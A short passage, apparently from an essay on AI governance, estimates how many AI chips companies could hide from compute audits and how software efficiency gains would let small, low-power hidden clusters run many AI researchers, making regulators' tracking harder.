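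Secret research is another weakness. Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could limit errors to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, OpenAI could have hidden about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By the earlier rough calculation, those chips could run about half a million AI workers. But running that many would leave almost no chips for experiments, so a secret project of that size would probably be much slower than an open one.

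Better software makes hidden chips more useful. After a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency, about 1,700 H100-equivalents could run as many AI researchers as OpenAI's entire stock of 1.74 million could before. They would need about 2.4 megawatts, compared with 700 megawatts for a site like Anthropic's Indiana campus, and would be far harder to find. Whoever owned them would first have to develop, buy or steal the better software. To control such projects, a regulator would have to track ever smaller groups of chips and make sure that AI companies guarded their research well.
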